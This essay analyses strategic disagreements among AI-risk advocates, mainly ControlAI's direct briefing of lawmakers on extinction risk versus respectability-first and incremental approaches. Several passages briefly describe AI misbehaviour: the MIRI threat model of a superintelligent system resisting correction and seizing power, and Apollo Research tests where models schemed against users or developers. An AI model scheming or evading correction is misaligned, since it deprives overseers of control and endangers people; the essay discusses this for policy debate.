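# Pressing lawmakers directly on AI extinction risk, or building respectability first: the strategic debate and the evidence

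## What do advocates disagree about?

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical form of AI that would far exceed human ability across most domains. Some researchers and campaigners think companies may build it within a few years and that it could then kill everyone. They want governments to step in, but they disagree about how to get them to do so. Some tell lawmakers plainly about the risk of extinction and ask for a ban on superintelligence. Others first build up their standing with officials, begin with harms people can already see, or seek smaller laws, because they think politicians cannot yet accept more. The dispute is about political tactics, but it also involves beliefs about honesty and about how much time is left.

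Groups define superintelligence differently. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan*, the founding document of a campaign that began with British lawmakers, defines it as systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues define it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A Future of Life Institute press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), includes any AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. A ban using the Institute's definition would apply sooner than one using ControlAI's.

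Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, give a typical account of the danger. An automated training process shapes a modern AI's behaviour by setting hundreds of billions or even trillions of numerical weights. Nobody can read from those weights why the system made a given choice, or edit them to install a chosen goal. Training may therefore produce a system whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended; preventing this is the alignment problem. People can correct a system while they remain more capable than it is, but a far more capable system could resist correction and take power permanently. It might then kill people on purpose, for instance to stop them from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something that does not depend on human survival. AI that automates AI research could produce such systems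 within months or a few years.

Many experts doubt all or part of this. Insiders call their guesses at the odds p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that no scientific method produces these figures, and that some people who quote one mean literal extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in its 2023 survey of AI researchers was a 5 percent chance of extinction or something like it, and 10 percent on one wording of the question. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to answer that survey and objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of its questions assume the viewpoint of people who already believe in the danger. In another survey, described in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned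 about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry. Both results can be right, since a person may put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about something nearer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, notes that views on how likely people are to lose control of AI vary widely.

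### Three choices

Arguments about tactics tend to conflate what to say, what to ask for and whom to address. An advocate can combine these choices freely, for example by warning of extinction but requesting only a reporting law, or by demanding a ban while talking mostly about jobs. ControlAI and its allies defend the direct approach, which means warning decision-makers explicitly about extinction and asking for the policy one thinks sufficient, without preparing opinion first.

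Advocates disagree about how openly to speak of extinction. ControlAI, MIRI and the protest movement PauseAI all do so openly. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) reports rejecting advice from several people to save up credibility and stay well inside the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support at a given time without losing public backing. Policy institutes have more often taken such advice. The head of the French think tank CeSIA reports in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss extinction freely in private blur the message in public. CeSIA itself took the page on risks off its website, which its head now calls an error. About ten organisations once drafted a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, because they feared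 officials would stop reading. CeSIA refused to sign and sent its own. This account comes from one insider who raises money for advocacy, but it includes an admission against the writer's own organisation. The writer still thinks bluntness can be wrong for a first meeting if the proposed measure makes sense without any belief in catastrophe.

Other groups speak about both kinds of harm. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, also works with Florida's state agencies on the dangers of AI companion apps, as the announcements beside Hardin's release show. PauseAI UK organised a march with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with AI's existing harms, and the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

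Advocates' demands range from a worldwide halt to modest duties for companies. MIRI wants the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems. Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty to do this. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. PauseAI wants a pause, which a binding treaty would eventually secure. ControlAI wants to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence, prohibit precursors such as automated AI research, and license other advanced AI.

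Incremental policy consists of smaller laws, such as reporting or testing requirements, that advocates seek both for their own value and as steps toward stronger laws. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives examples of modest aims that governments might welcome for other reasons. These include support for protective technologies such as faster vaccine development, better government monitoring of what AI can do, and preparation for an AI-related crisis.

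Groups with the largest demands also back small measures. MIRI asks governments to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt AI development if they later decide to. Its Technical Governance Team also welcomed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a far narrower bill from the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a participant's account of a PauseAI gathering in the United States, describes activists meeting congressional staff to ask for both a treaty with China and that same bill. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes call the pause itself an instrument, chosen because a movement needs one clear demand, and would drop it for a better one.

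Advocates who agree on the message still disagree about whom to address. ControlAI relies on briefings, meetings in which advocates explain the issue to lawmakers or their staff, and reports the share of briefed lawmakers who then publicly support its campaign. Da Rui and Fournes, who write for PauseAI, doubt that briefings are enough. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing from ControlAI, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because no voter has ever written to her about it. They say they met a real case in Brussels, where the parliamentarian Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore concentrates on building a body of voters whom politicians can see and count, and only occasionally briefs politicians. (PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leaders and approach.) MIRI addresses policymakers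 first, but also the public, technical specialists, and policymakers' advisers, especially advisers with national security experience.

Technical evaluators don't fit this scheme well. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and Apollo Research, which studies their safety outside the companies, mainly produce evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* notes that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, ties that help its work but also create at least the appearance of a conflict of interest. Campaigners still need this kind of evidence. Scher and colleagues, for example, base part of their case for a treaty on documented misbehaviour by current models.

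| Group | Main message | Main demand | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Extinction | Ban on superintelligence, limits on precursors, licensing | Lawmakers, then officials, media and civil society |
| MIRI | Extinction | Worldwide halt; an "off-switch" in the meantime | Policymakers, their advisers, the public, specialists |
| PauseAI | Extinction and other catastrophes | Pause by treaty | The public |
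| Future of Life Institute | Many harms, extinction among them | Conditional prohibition; state and federal safety rules | The public, prominent figures, governments |
| Policy institutes | Varies; often risk in general terms | Monitoring, crisis planning, enforcement of existing rules | Officials and advisers |
| Technical evaluators | Measured behaviour of AI models | Seldom a law of their own | Developers, researchers, governments |

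### From specialists to public statements

For about two decades, the people who worried about superintelligence spoke mostly to one another. MIRI (2024) writes that its founders started it in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, because they believed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, concluded that this belief was wrong, and the organisation turned to alignment around 2003. It mainly reached out to people who might do technical work. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe".

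ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed the audience for warnings about AI risk. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). That same year Chuck Schumer, then majority leader of the US Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI's chief executive, who attended, had not expected such interest. MIRI made policy and communications its priorities.

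On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories from the field, who endorsed no policy by signing. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and notes that Meta's leaders had not signed. In the text accompanying the *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers said that people found it hard to voice such concerns, and that they wanted experts to know how many others shared them. The announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed hope that the statement would move extinction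 risk further into the Overton window.

Official interest then faded. Whittlestone contrasts Britain's "AI Safety Summit" of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025, the "AI Action Summit", where US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to discuss AI safety.

The second landmark was the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Steve Bannon, a former aide to Donald Trump, Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and Prince Harry. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 signatures and described the letter as building on the center's own 2023 statement. The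 2023 statement names extinction but makes no specific demand, whereas the 2025 statement makes a large demand and mentions extinction only in an introductory paragraph, at the end of a list that starts with people becoming economically obsolete. Someone who cared only about jobs could therefore sign it. Some signatories did not think they were asking for a ban. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures.

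In February 2026 Gabriel Alfour, who devised ControlAI's plan, published an essay accusing think tanks, evaluators, company safety teams and donors of spending a decade finding respectable things to do instead of telling people plainly about extinction risk. MIRI had made a similar complaint in 2024, writing that many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with it in private but softened the message in public. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* had already warned against proposing rules because of extinction risk while giving other reasons for them.

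### The people called "persuasion-first"

Alfour complained that these organisations treat persuasion as the obstacle, when most lawmakers have never heard of the problem. This complaint gave rise to the label "persuasion-first advocacy" for work that treats credibility and prepared opinion as conditions for larger demands. Mostly critics use the term, and it describes some of their targets poorly. Whittlestone, for example, recommends both putting better arguments for AI safety directly to decision-makers and seeking measures that also serve other goals. Whittlestone says those other goals must be genuine, and that advocates should not introduce safety policy under false pretences. Whittlestone also wants regulation drafted and ready for a focusing event, a sudden and visible event that forces a problem onto the political agenda. PauseAI is preparing for such an event too, but by recruiting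 people instead of drafting rules.

Advocates who favor building respectability first want officials, experts and journalists to see them as serious, moderate and credible. Their case rests on how little time policymakers have. In the online post *tlevin's shortform* (2024), Trevor Levin argues that busy officials judge proposals by signs of credibility and consensus, so one group's extreme demand can discredit its allies. Social scientists call the influence of a movement's more extreme groups on its moderate ones the radical flank effect, and it can help as well as harm. Da Rui and Fournes expect it to help, and they count radical activists who widen the Overton window, the range of ideas considered politically acceptable, among the roles a movement needs. Levin admits he knows of little systematic evidence either way.

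Levin objects mainly to radical demands and much less to talk of extinction. Levin praises the May 2023 statement but regrets Yudkowsky's article in *Time* that year, which called for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Levin reports that people in policy circles still cite the article as proof that people worried about AI want to bomb data centres. Levin argues that small wins are good in themselves and leave less to ask for later. For example, once a government office has the authority to collect reports on AI models, a later law need only expand that authority. MIRI replies that anything less than a shutdown will fail to prevent disaster. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much time is left. Levin thinks gradual gains are the better route even if only five years remain, but concedes that if there were no time to build on them, it would be better to try for the policy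 one believes would work, even with a 2 percent chance of getting it.

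## How does the Direct Institutional Plan work?

The Direct Institutional Plan has two steps. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that would lead to it. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists and civil society groups, and try to convince each one to take a public position on those policies. ControlAI has done much of the first step by writing the policy paper *A Narrow Path*, briefs for individual countries, and draft bills for Britain and the United States. One proposed rule would require companies to show, before running an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. Anyone can take part in the second step, with or without ControlAI, by approaching officials and reporters in their own country.

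Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, presents the plan as a response to the problem that lawmakers and the public do not know about the danger. On this view, advocates who worry about the Overton window are preparing for a rejection that has not happened, because hardly anyone has raised the issue.

### Attention, information, persuasion, action

Alfour divides the work into four stages. Attention means getting someone to listen. ControlAI does this with advertisements for the public and unsolicited emails to politicians. Information means telling them about the situation, in person if they are politicians. Persuasion means getting them to care, and action means getting them to do something about it.

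Alfour considers persuasion the easiest stage because people already want to stay alive, so someone who learns that AI might kill everyone needs no further reason to care. ControlAI therefore skips it. The group spent most of its early effort on attention and information, and in early 2026 it was turning to action. Action is difficult because a single representative has very little power, so campaigners have to find something useful for each person to do.

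Alfour concludes that policy organisations should stop talking about the Overton window until they have informed lawmakers. Once all politicians know about the danger, it may be reasonable to consider practical compromises. Alfour suggests that politicians could show they know by publicly supporting a campaign. This is a strange test, because a lawmaker can understand the argument and still decline to sign.

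### One lawmaker's path

Leticia García Martínez leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she describes starting with parliamentarians who already had an interest in AI, finding this slow, and then writing to many others. A member of Parliament who has no special interest in technology and has never heard of ControlAI may well ignore her first two emails. She keeps writing, politely, because a reply often depends on which email happens to be at the top of the inbox. Nobody has been angry about the repeated emails, and some have thanked her.

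An MP has three to five staff, who mostly deal with constituents' problems and have no time to study AI. Two people from ControlAI usually give the briefing, which takes about 45 minutes. They open by showing the MP the 2023 extinction statement, because if they simply claimed that AI could cause extinction, the MP would ask how, and unknown campaigners would have to prove it. They explain who Hinton and Bengio are and point out the heads of the AI companies among the signatories, and the MP may spot Bill Gates further down. Then they explain that developers "grow" an AI by training it rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They may show tests by Apollo Research in which AI models schemed against their users or developers. They also bring opinion polls and newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

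An MP will probably have doubts. If the MP suspects company heads of exaggerating the risk to attract investors, the campaigners reply that Hinton left Google to speak freely and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to do the same. One parliamentarian assured them that a company's board would stop a dangerous project. García Martínez suggests answering this by asking whether boards always prevent harm.

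*Meeting Cheat Sheet*, a guide for volunteers that draws on ControlAI's experience but is not an official ControlAI document, outlines a 30-minute version of the meeting. It warns against leading with doom and provides answers to eleven common objections. At least one of these answers is wrong. It tells volunteers to say that experts who disagree about the danger still put it at 10 percent or more, but the median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 5 percent.

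At the end of the briefing, ControlAI asks the MP to publicly support a short statement, which García Martínez reproduces in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Signatories note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads say reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also praise specialised AI, warn that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and urge Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. More than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version had predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction".

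An MP who signs the statement commits to less than ControlAI itself advocates. The MP endorses the security warning directly but only reports the extinction warning as the opinion of others, and asks for regulation without mentioning a ban. ControlAI argues for a ban in later conversations, once lawmakers know the subject better. The direct approach therefore also starts with a smaller request, but it differs from the incremental approach because lawmakers hear about extinction at the first meeting.

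ControlAI then asks the MP to introduce a colleague, and hopes the MP will speak about superintelligence in a debate, an article or an interview. The last stage is parliamentary action, such as questioning ministers or proposing a law. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* names one supporter who reached this stage, the MP Alex Sobel, who drafted an amendment on emergency shutdowns of AI systems with ControlAI's help. Early on, one parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain that they could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do, and García Martínez now brings up next steps sooner.

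### Why ControlAI counts signatures

ControlAI copied this procedure from the sales funnel, in which a company tracks how many potential customers get from each step to the next. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain that when a goal is too distant to work on directly, they choose the most ambitious nearer goal that they can act on and count. They contrast this with successes that depend on exceptional people, such as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on the danger, because nobody can publish a book like that every week. But a recent graduate can take responsibility for a number and try to raise it. Their best evidence is Canada, where one employee with no previous policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

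After counting signatures, ControlAI began counting public declarations by individual lawmakers. A declaration counts only if it explicitly mentions extinction risk from AI or preventing superintelligence, and only if ControlAI had briefed that lawmaker beforehand. Miotti and colleagues believe that clear definitions stop employees from fooling themselves about their progress. The definitions do prevent vague claims of success, but an exact count can still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. A list of signatures, for example, does not show how many signatories would defy their party to vote for a ban. ControlAI responds by adding a harder measure as it gets better at the easier one.

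ControlAI also wants the signatures to create common knowledge, meaning that lawmakers know about the danger and know that their colleagues know. The first signatories take the biggest risk of looking foolish. According to García Martínez, the first ten or so were the hardest to get, and support then grew steadily to between 40 and 50. After that it grew faster, because supporters introduced colleagues, constituents sent more emails, and MPs felt safer joining people they trusted. Miotti, ControlAI's chief executive, expects the same effect across borders, since campaigners in Canada, Germany and the United States could point to dozens of British supporters from the start.

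This explanation is plausible, but other things were changing at the same time. García Martínez mentions the visible pace of AI development and the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some parliamentarians to doubt existing laws and look into AI more closely. So ControlAI probably benefited from concern about a nearer harm that it no longer campaigns on. Its method also relies more on respectability than Alfour's essay suggests. The list of famous scientists gives an unknown campaigner credibility, and each parliamentarian who signs adds more.

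### Why it talks only about extinction

ControlAI once campaigned against deepfakes, but since the end of 2024 it has worked only on extinction risk from superintelligence. It considers staff time spent promoting other issues, such as job losses or autonomous weapons, a failure.

Miotti and colleagues give a strategic reason for keeping the message narrow. A ban would be expensive, so governments would face constant pressure to settle for half-measures. They think that only people who believe human survival depends on the ban would hold out. Someone who just dislikes AI might be satisfied with a weak law that leaves companies free to build superintelligence. They cite the environmental movement as a warning. In their view, it gathered supporters with many different grievances, lost its focus, and ended up opposing nuclear power, which would have helped against climate change. Miotti adds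 that a narrow message makes the campaign less likely to feed a general movement against technology.

Pressing lawmakers directly on extinction risk leaves ControlAI with a smaller pool of potential allies. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, the head of CeSIA, raises the possibility that people come to worry about AI catastrophe through issues they already care about, such as jobs or mental health. If so, ControlAI is turning away people it could have won over later. Segerie knows of only one systematic report on the question and wants much more research.

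### From awareness to an international ban

Parliaments rarely negotiate treaties, so ControlAI needs a way to get from briefing lawmakers to changing government policy. Miotti and colleagues think ministries seldom take bold positions on their own. In their view, officials respond to colleagues, advisers, family and the news. They also respond to voters, through polls and elections, and to legislatures, which can withhold money or, in parliamentary systems, bring down a government. If enough of these influences favor a ban, it can become one of a country's main priorities.

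The plan depends on people throughout society knowing about the danger. If only one small faction demanded a ban, governments would ignore it or push it out. The plan therefore targets journalists and other public figures as well as lawmakers, and uses mass advertising to reach the public. ControlAI also wants to work in many countries at once. It gives priority to the G7 because it considers them the most powerful countries that campaigners can influence democratically. Countries would pass their own laws first and then build towards a treaty.

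China is the hardest part of this theory. Briefings and advertisements may pressure a government that has to win elections, but they have no obvious equivalent in Beijing. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (September 2026), Miotti argues that an American ban must come with a joint policy by the United States and its allies to prevent and deter the development of superintelligence anywhere, starting with bilateral agreements. The theory therefore depends on China either deciding that a ban is in its interest or facing a coalition strong enough to deter it. Awareness in democracies could help create such a coalition, but the coalition might still fail to deter China.

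### What the money would buy

Miotti and colleagues estimate that a budget of $50 million a year would give about a 10 percent chance of achieving an international ban, and that $500 million would give about a 30 percent chance. By these estimates, ten times the money would only triple the chance of success.

The smaller budget would pay for about 18 people to brief the US Congress, enough in principle to reach every member within three to six months. ControlAI could also match its British effort in the other G7 countries and the institutions of the European Union. About $16 million would go on advertising, which could show its messages to a tenth of American adults about 30 times each. ControlAI also hopes to expand its mailing list from 180,000 people to 2 million within a year. About 2 percent of recipients currently contact their lawmakers when asked. If that rate held, each appeal to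 the larger list would produce about 40,000 responses.

These spending plans are fairly detailed, but the odds come mostly from gut feeling, according to a footnote in the proposal. When readers objected, one of its three writers explained that two of them had guessed separately and arrived at similar figures. This writer had started by estimating the chance of passing each obstacle in turn, but switched to intuition because a long list of obstacles tends to push such estimates too low. Other readers pointed out that ControlAI had shown no forecasting record that would justify trusting the numbers.

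The footnote lists six conditions:

1. ControlAI keeps a good internal culture while growing very fast.
2. Its cost estimates, such as the number of people an advertisement reaches per dollar, hold up.
3. The method works at this scale, and donors keep paying if a ban takes longer than a year.
4. The issue becomes one of the ten most prominent in the United States and two or three other major countries.
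5. Governments act on a correct understanding of the danger and are not distracted into ineffective measures.
6. The major powers, including the United States and China, join and try to enforce a ban, or the countries behind it can deter everyone else.

For there to be a 10 percent chance that all six conditions hold, each must have about a 68 percent chance on average, given that the earlier ones have held. If each had a 50 percent chance, the combined chance would be below 2 percent. The fourth condition alone is demanding. Segerie reported in mid-2026 that about 1 percent of Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem, although concern was rising fast. The 10 percent estimate is best read as a statement of how hopeful ControlAI's leaders are.

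### Does an extinction threat remove conflicts of interest?

ControlAI's optimism depends on what Miotti and colleagues call an "asymmetric war". Most political campaigns are expensive because each side has to outspend the other. They argue that extinction is different because it would kill rich and poor, left and right, Americans and Chinese. Few people would knowingly gamble with human survival to get superintelligence, so opponents would find it hard to divide the public. They say this is why $50 million might be enough when campaigns on major issues cost at least ten times as much. Their own examples fall somewhat short of that, at roughly four to eight times as much. They put American spending at about $400 million on abortion and $185 million on marijuana in 2024, and at $220 million on a ballot measure called Proposition 22.

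The argument also assumes that everyone agrees about the danger. People share an interest in avoiding extinction but disagree about how likely it is, and anyone who thinks it very unlikely will mostly see a ban's drawbacks. Miotti and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the proposal that a ban would slow the improvement of general-purpose AI, sacrifice economic and military advantages, and require expensive rewards and penalties to bring in countries that refuse to join.

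Some of those who would bear these costs are already resisting. According to Miotti, lobbyists in Washington earned nearly $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, and an election fund opposed to AI regulation raised more than $125 million, partly from OpenAI's Greg Brockman. In Britain, lgonza used official disclosures to count at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, compared with about one for ControlAI. This overstates the imbalance, because ControlAI mainly approached ordinary MPs and peers. lgonza also belongs to a group that works with ControlAI. Even so, ministers were hearing mostly from companies that want to build more advanced AI.

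ControlAI wants a licensing system, but governments have interests of their own. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes a US administration that favours innovation and has ruled out mandatory licensing before companies release new models. In September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* points out that Trump seemed not to know the word's technical meaning, so the remark does not show that he wants what ControlAI fears. It does show that he sees AI mainly as a source of growth and does not want to restrain it.

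Miotti replies that the estimate already allows for heavier lobbying as companies get closer to superintelligence, and he doubts that a better-funded ControlAI would provoke much more. That may be true, but it weakens the case that ControlAI can win cheaply. If companies will spend heavily whatever ControlAI does, its campaign looks more like the expensive contests its leaders want to distinguish it from.

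A related worry is that warnings could speed up the race. Segerie cites the AI researcher Richard Ngo's argument that raising alarm without concrete proposals can lead people to race and to found new companies such as OpenAI. One reader of ControlAI's proposal feared that politicians who grasped the power of superintelligence would want it for military use and social control. ControlAI answered that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had acted as an entrepreneur and a researcher normally do, whereas democracies spread decisions across many people, which should favour caution. Another reader replied that politics had also produced the atomic bomb. The plan meets Ngo's condition by giving lawmakers a specific proposal along with the warning, but it can't guarantee which of the two they will act on.

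### Is awareness or persuasion the bottleneck?

Part of this dispute is about the meaning of "persuasion". Alfour uses the word for getting people to care. One reader of the essay objected that persuading normally means convincing someone that a claim is true, which comes after telling them about it. ControlAI's briefings involve a good deal of persuasion in that sense, since campaigners choose which names to show first, answer doubts and keep testing new examples. The plan's second step also includes convincing people to take a stance.

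The evidence supports a narrower version of Alfour's point. Most of the lawmakers ControlAI met had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk, so they could hardly have considered and rejected it. Miotti and colleagues say that a single honest conversation is often enough to win someone's support. But by lgonza's count, only a little under half of the lawmakers who met ControlAI without already supporting its campaign went on to sign. For the rest, information alone did not lead even to a signature, though some of them may have been convinced but cautious.

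Segerie had a similar experience. After Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, officials Segerie met took cyberattacks more seriously but went no further, and some asked whether it was all hype. Segerie also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who found that officials in global policy circles know about human-level AI but dismiss it, partly because they see it as an American imperialist idea. Segerie responds that they need to hear from advocates independent of American companies. Changing the messenger in this way would be a form of persuasion.

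Another reader accepted that attention and information might be enough for easy gestures, such as signing a vague statement, but argued that lawmakers must adopt the worldview behind a law before they will stop companies from making a great deal of money. In the essay, Alfour had already called it fair to object that signing a statement isn't regulation, but asked readers why they look for reasons to discount direct evidence of success. Replying to this reader, Alfour agreed that the statements existed and the laws did not, and asked for a definition of "real" action that meant more than "hard" or "not yet done". Alfour's stated aim is a series of public, checkable political actions, each harder and more important than the last.

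That is a sensible way to organise a campaign, but the early actions are little indication of whether the last ones will follow. In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence, and the British government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

### Segerie's ladder

Segerie largely shares Alfour's diagnosis. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Segerie sorts policymakers into four levels. At Level 0 they know that serious people see a big problem, and at Level 1 they are convinced too. At Level 2 they actively push for safety, and at Level 3 they do so even when they are alone or it hurts their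 own interests. Senior policymakers are typically below Level 0 when Segerie first meets them. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, which Segerie places at Level 0 or 1. Only about three had reached Level 3.

The two schemes match approximately as follows.

| Alfour's stage | What ControlAI does with a lawmaker | Nearest level on Segerie's ladder |
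|---|---|---|
| Attention | Emails and follow-ups | Below Level 0 |
| Information | Briefing, with the list of signatories | Level 0: aware |
| Persuasion | No separate step | Level 1: convinced |
| Action | Requests for a signature, a speech, a bill | Level 2: engaged; Level 3: champion |

They differ mainly in how much work each expects it to take to get from awareness to action. Segerie thinks a single conversation changes almost nothing, and cites a study by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. That figure does not apply directly to MPs in a 45-minute briefing, but it supports Segerie's advice that policymakers should hear the same message several times from independent sources, and that funders should stop treating such repetition as waste.

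ControlAI tries to reach all lawmakers and the public, while Segerie concentrates on the few people who set policy and on the advisers, staff and journalists around them. Segerie calls ControlAI's method the "outsider game" and praises it, but plays an "insider game", in which an advocate does not always open with the full argument about extinction. Insiders' results are harder to measure because many organisations may influence the same official over several years.

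A commenter proposed a more detailed ladder with eight levels, which Segerie welcomed. It distinguishes between private and public concern, and between taking a first step against the danger and making regular efforts that use up political capital. ControlAI's signatories have publicly stated their concern, so they are around Level 4, or Level 5 if signing counts as a first step. Lawmakers who would oppose their own party to fight for a ban would be at Level 6 or 7.

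## Why do others advise respectability and small steps?

ControlAI expects lawmakers to take a large demand seriously once somebody explains the reason for it. Trevor Levin, who has helped the foundation Open Philanthropy decide what to fund in AI governance, thinks an extreme demand can instead narrow the range of policies that people find acceptable. He thinks many advocates overlook this risk because they rely too heavily on the metaphor of the Overton window, which suggests that arguing for a policy outside the window will shift it toward that policy or, at worst, leave it where it was. Levin would pay more attention to two other metaphors, the ratchet and the poisoned well.

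### The ratchet and the poisoned well

In politics, the ratchet effect means that small gains are hard to reverse and that each one makes the next demand smaller. Levin's example of an office that collects reports on AI models comes from the executive order that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. Levin expected the office's staff to gain experience handling this information, and the rest of government to find it natural that they had it. The American farm lobby is an older example. Levin says it quietly makes friends with everybody and receives more than $10 billion in subsidies every year, which it built up gradually.

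President Trump revoked the executive order on returning to office in January 2025, as any president can do with a predecessor's order. A law is harder to undo because Congress has to pass another one. Advocates still disagree about whether the order helped while it lasted. In a discussion of *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, an essay arguing for more spending on advocacy, one participant thought that acting by executive order had made it harder to pass the laws that needed to follow. Another replied that companies that must report their models' bad behaviour have a strong reason to reduce it, even if no further rule follows.

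A radical demand can "poison the well" by damaging the credibility of its advocates' allies. Levin thinks large demands carry this risk partly because they are complicated. Amending the law on export controls is a modest request that follows a simple procedure. Creating an agency to license training runs is a much bigger request, so its advocates have more to explain and more chances to look ignorant of how government works.

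Some of Levin's readers doubted that Washington works this way. One with long experience there replied that Congress now passes few bills and that these tend to be very large, such as Obama's health care law or Biden's climate and semiconductor laws. Small proposals get through as part of a bill that Congress has to pass anyway. This helps Levin's case, since a reporting duty could be added to an aviation bill, whereas a worldwide halt to AI could not. Another reader had asked between 20 and 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. None mentioned radical ideas, and the nearest complaint was about visitors who could not understand why their proposal was stuck. That is useful evidence, but officials who had dismissed a group as cranks might have stopped meeting it, and so would have had no recent meeting to complain about.

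Anton Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, applies the argument to American politics in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had proposed a moratorium on building data centres, and the Republican Josh Hawley had sympathized with their concerns. Leicht thinks an alliance between the two parties' outer wings will put off the moderates whose votes decide what passes. Condemning the moratorium is an easy way for lawmakers who want to regulate AI to show that they aren't hostile to technology. Moderate Democrats such as Mark Warner and John Fetterman attacked the bill within hours.

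Their reaction shows that a radical bill makes enemies, but it doesn't show that any smaller bill lost votes because of it. Leicht also observes that a proposal from another moderate, Elissa Slotkin, hardly seemed to concern the same issues as the Sanders bill. Leicht takes this as a sign that the radicals aren't helping the moderates, but by the same reasoning the radicals may not be hurting them much either.

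Groups can also suffer for things they did not do. After a violent attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reported that the alleged attacker had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous couple of years. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Leicht had already warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that people who stir up mass concern about AI will not be able to control what it turns into.

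### When a large demand half succeeds

Leicht also objects that a partly successful campaign for a pause could be worse than a failed one, whereas even a weak climate law cuts some emissions. If only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would gradually move to countries where democratic voters have less influence over AI. A treaty would prevent this, but it would take years to negotiate. Politicians facing an election would have a strong incentive to pass a domestic pause, claim victory and promise a treaty later. The people most worried about extinction would have little power to stop them, because the groups worried about jobs or the environment are much larger.

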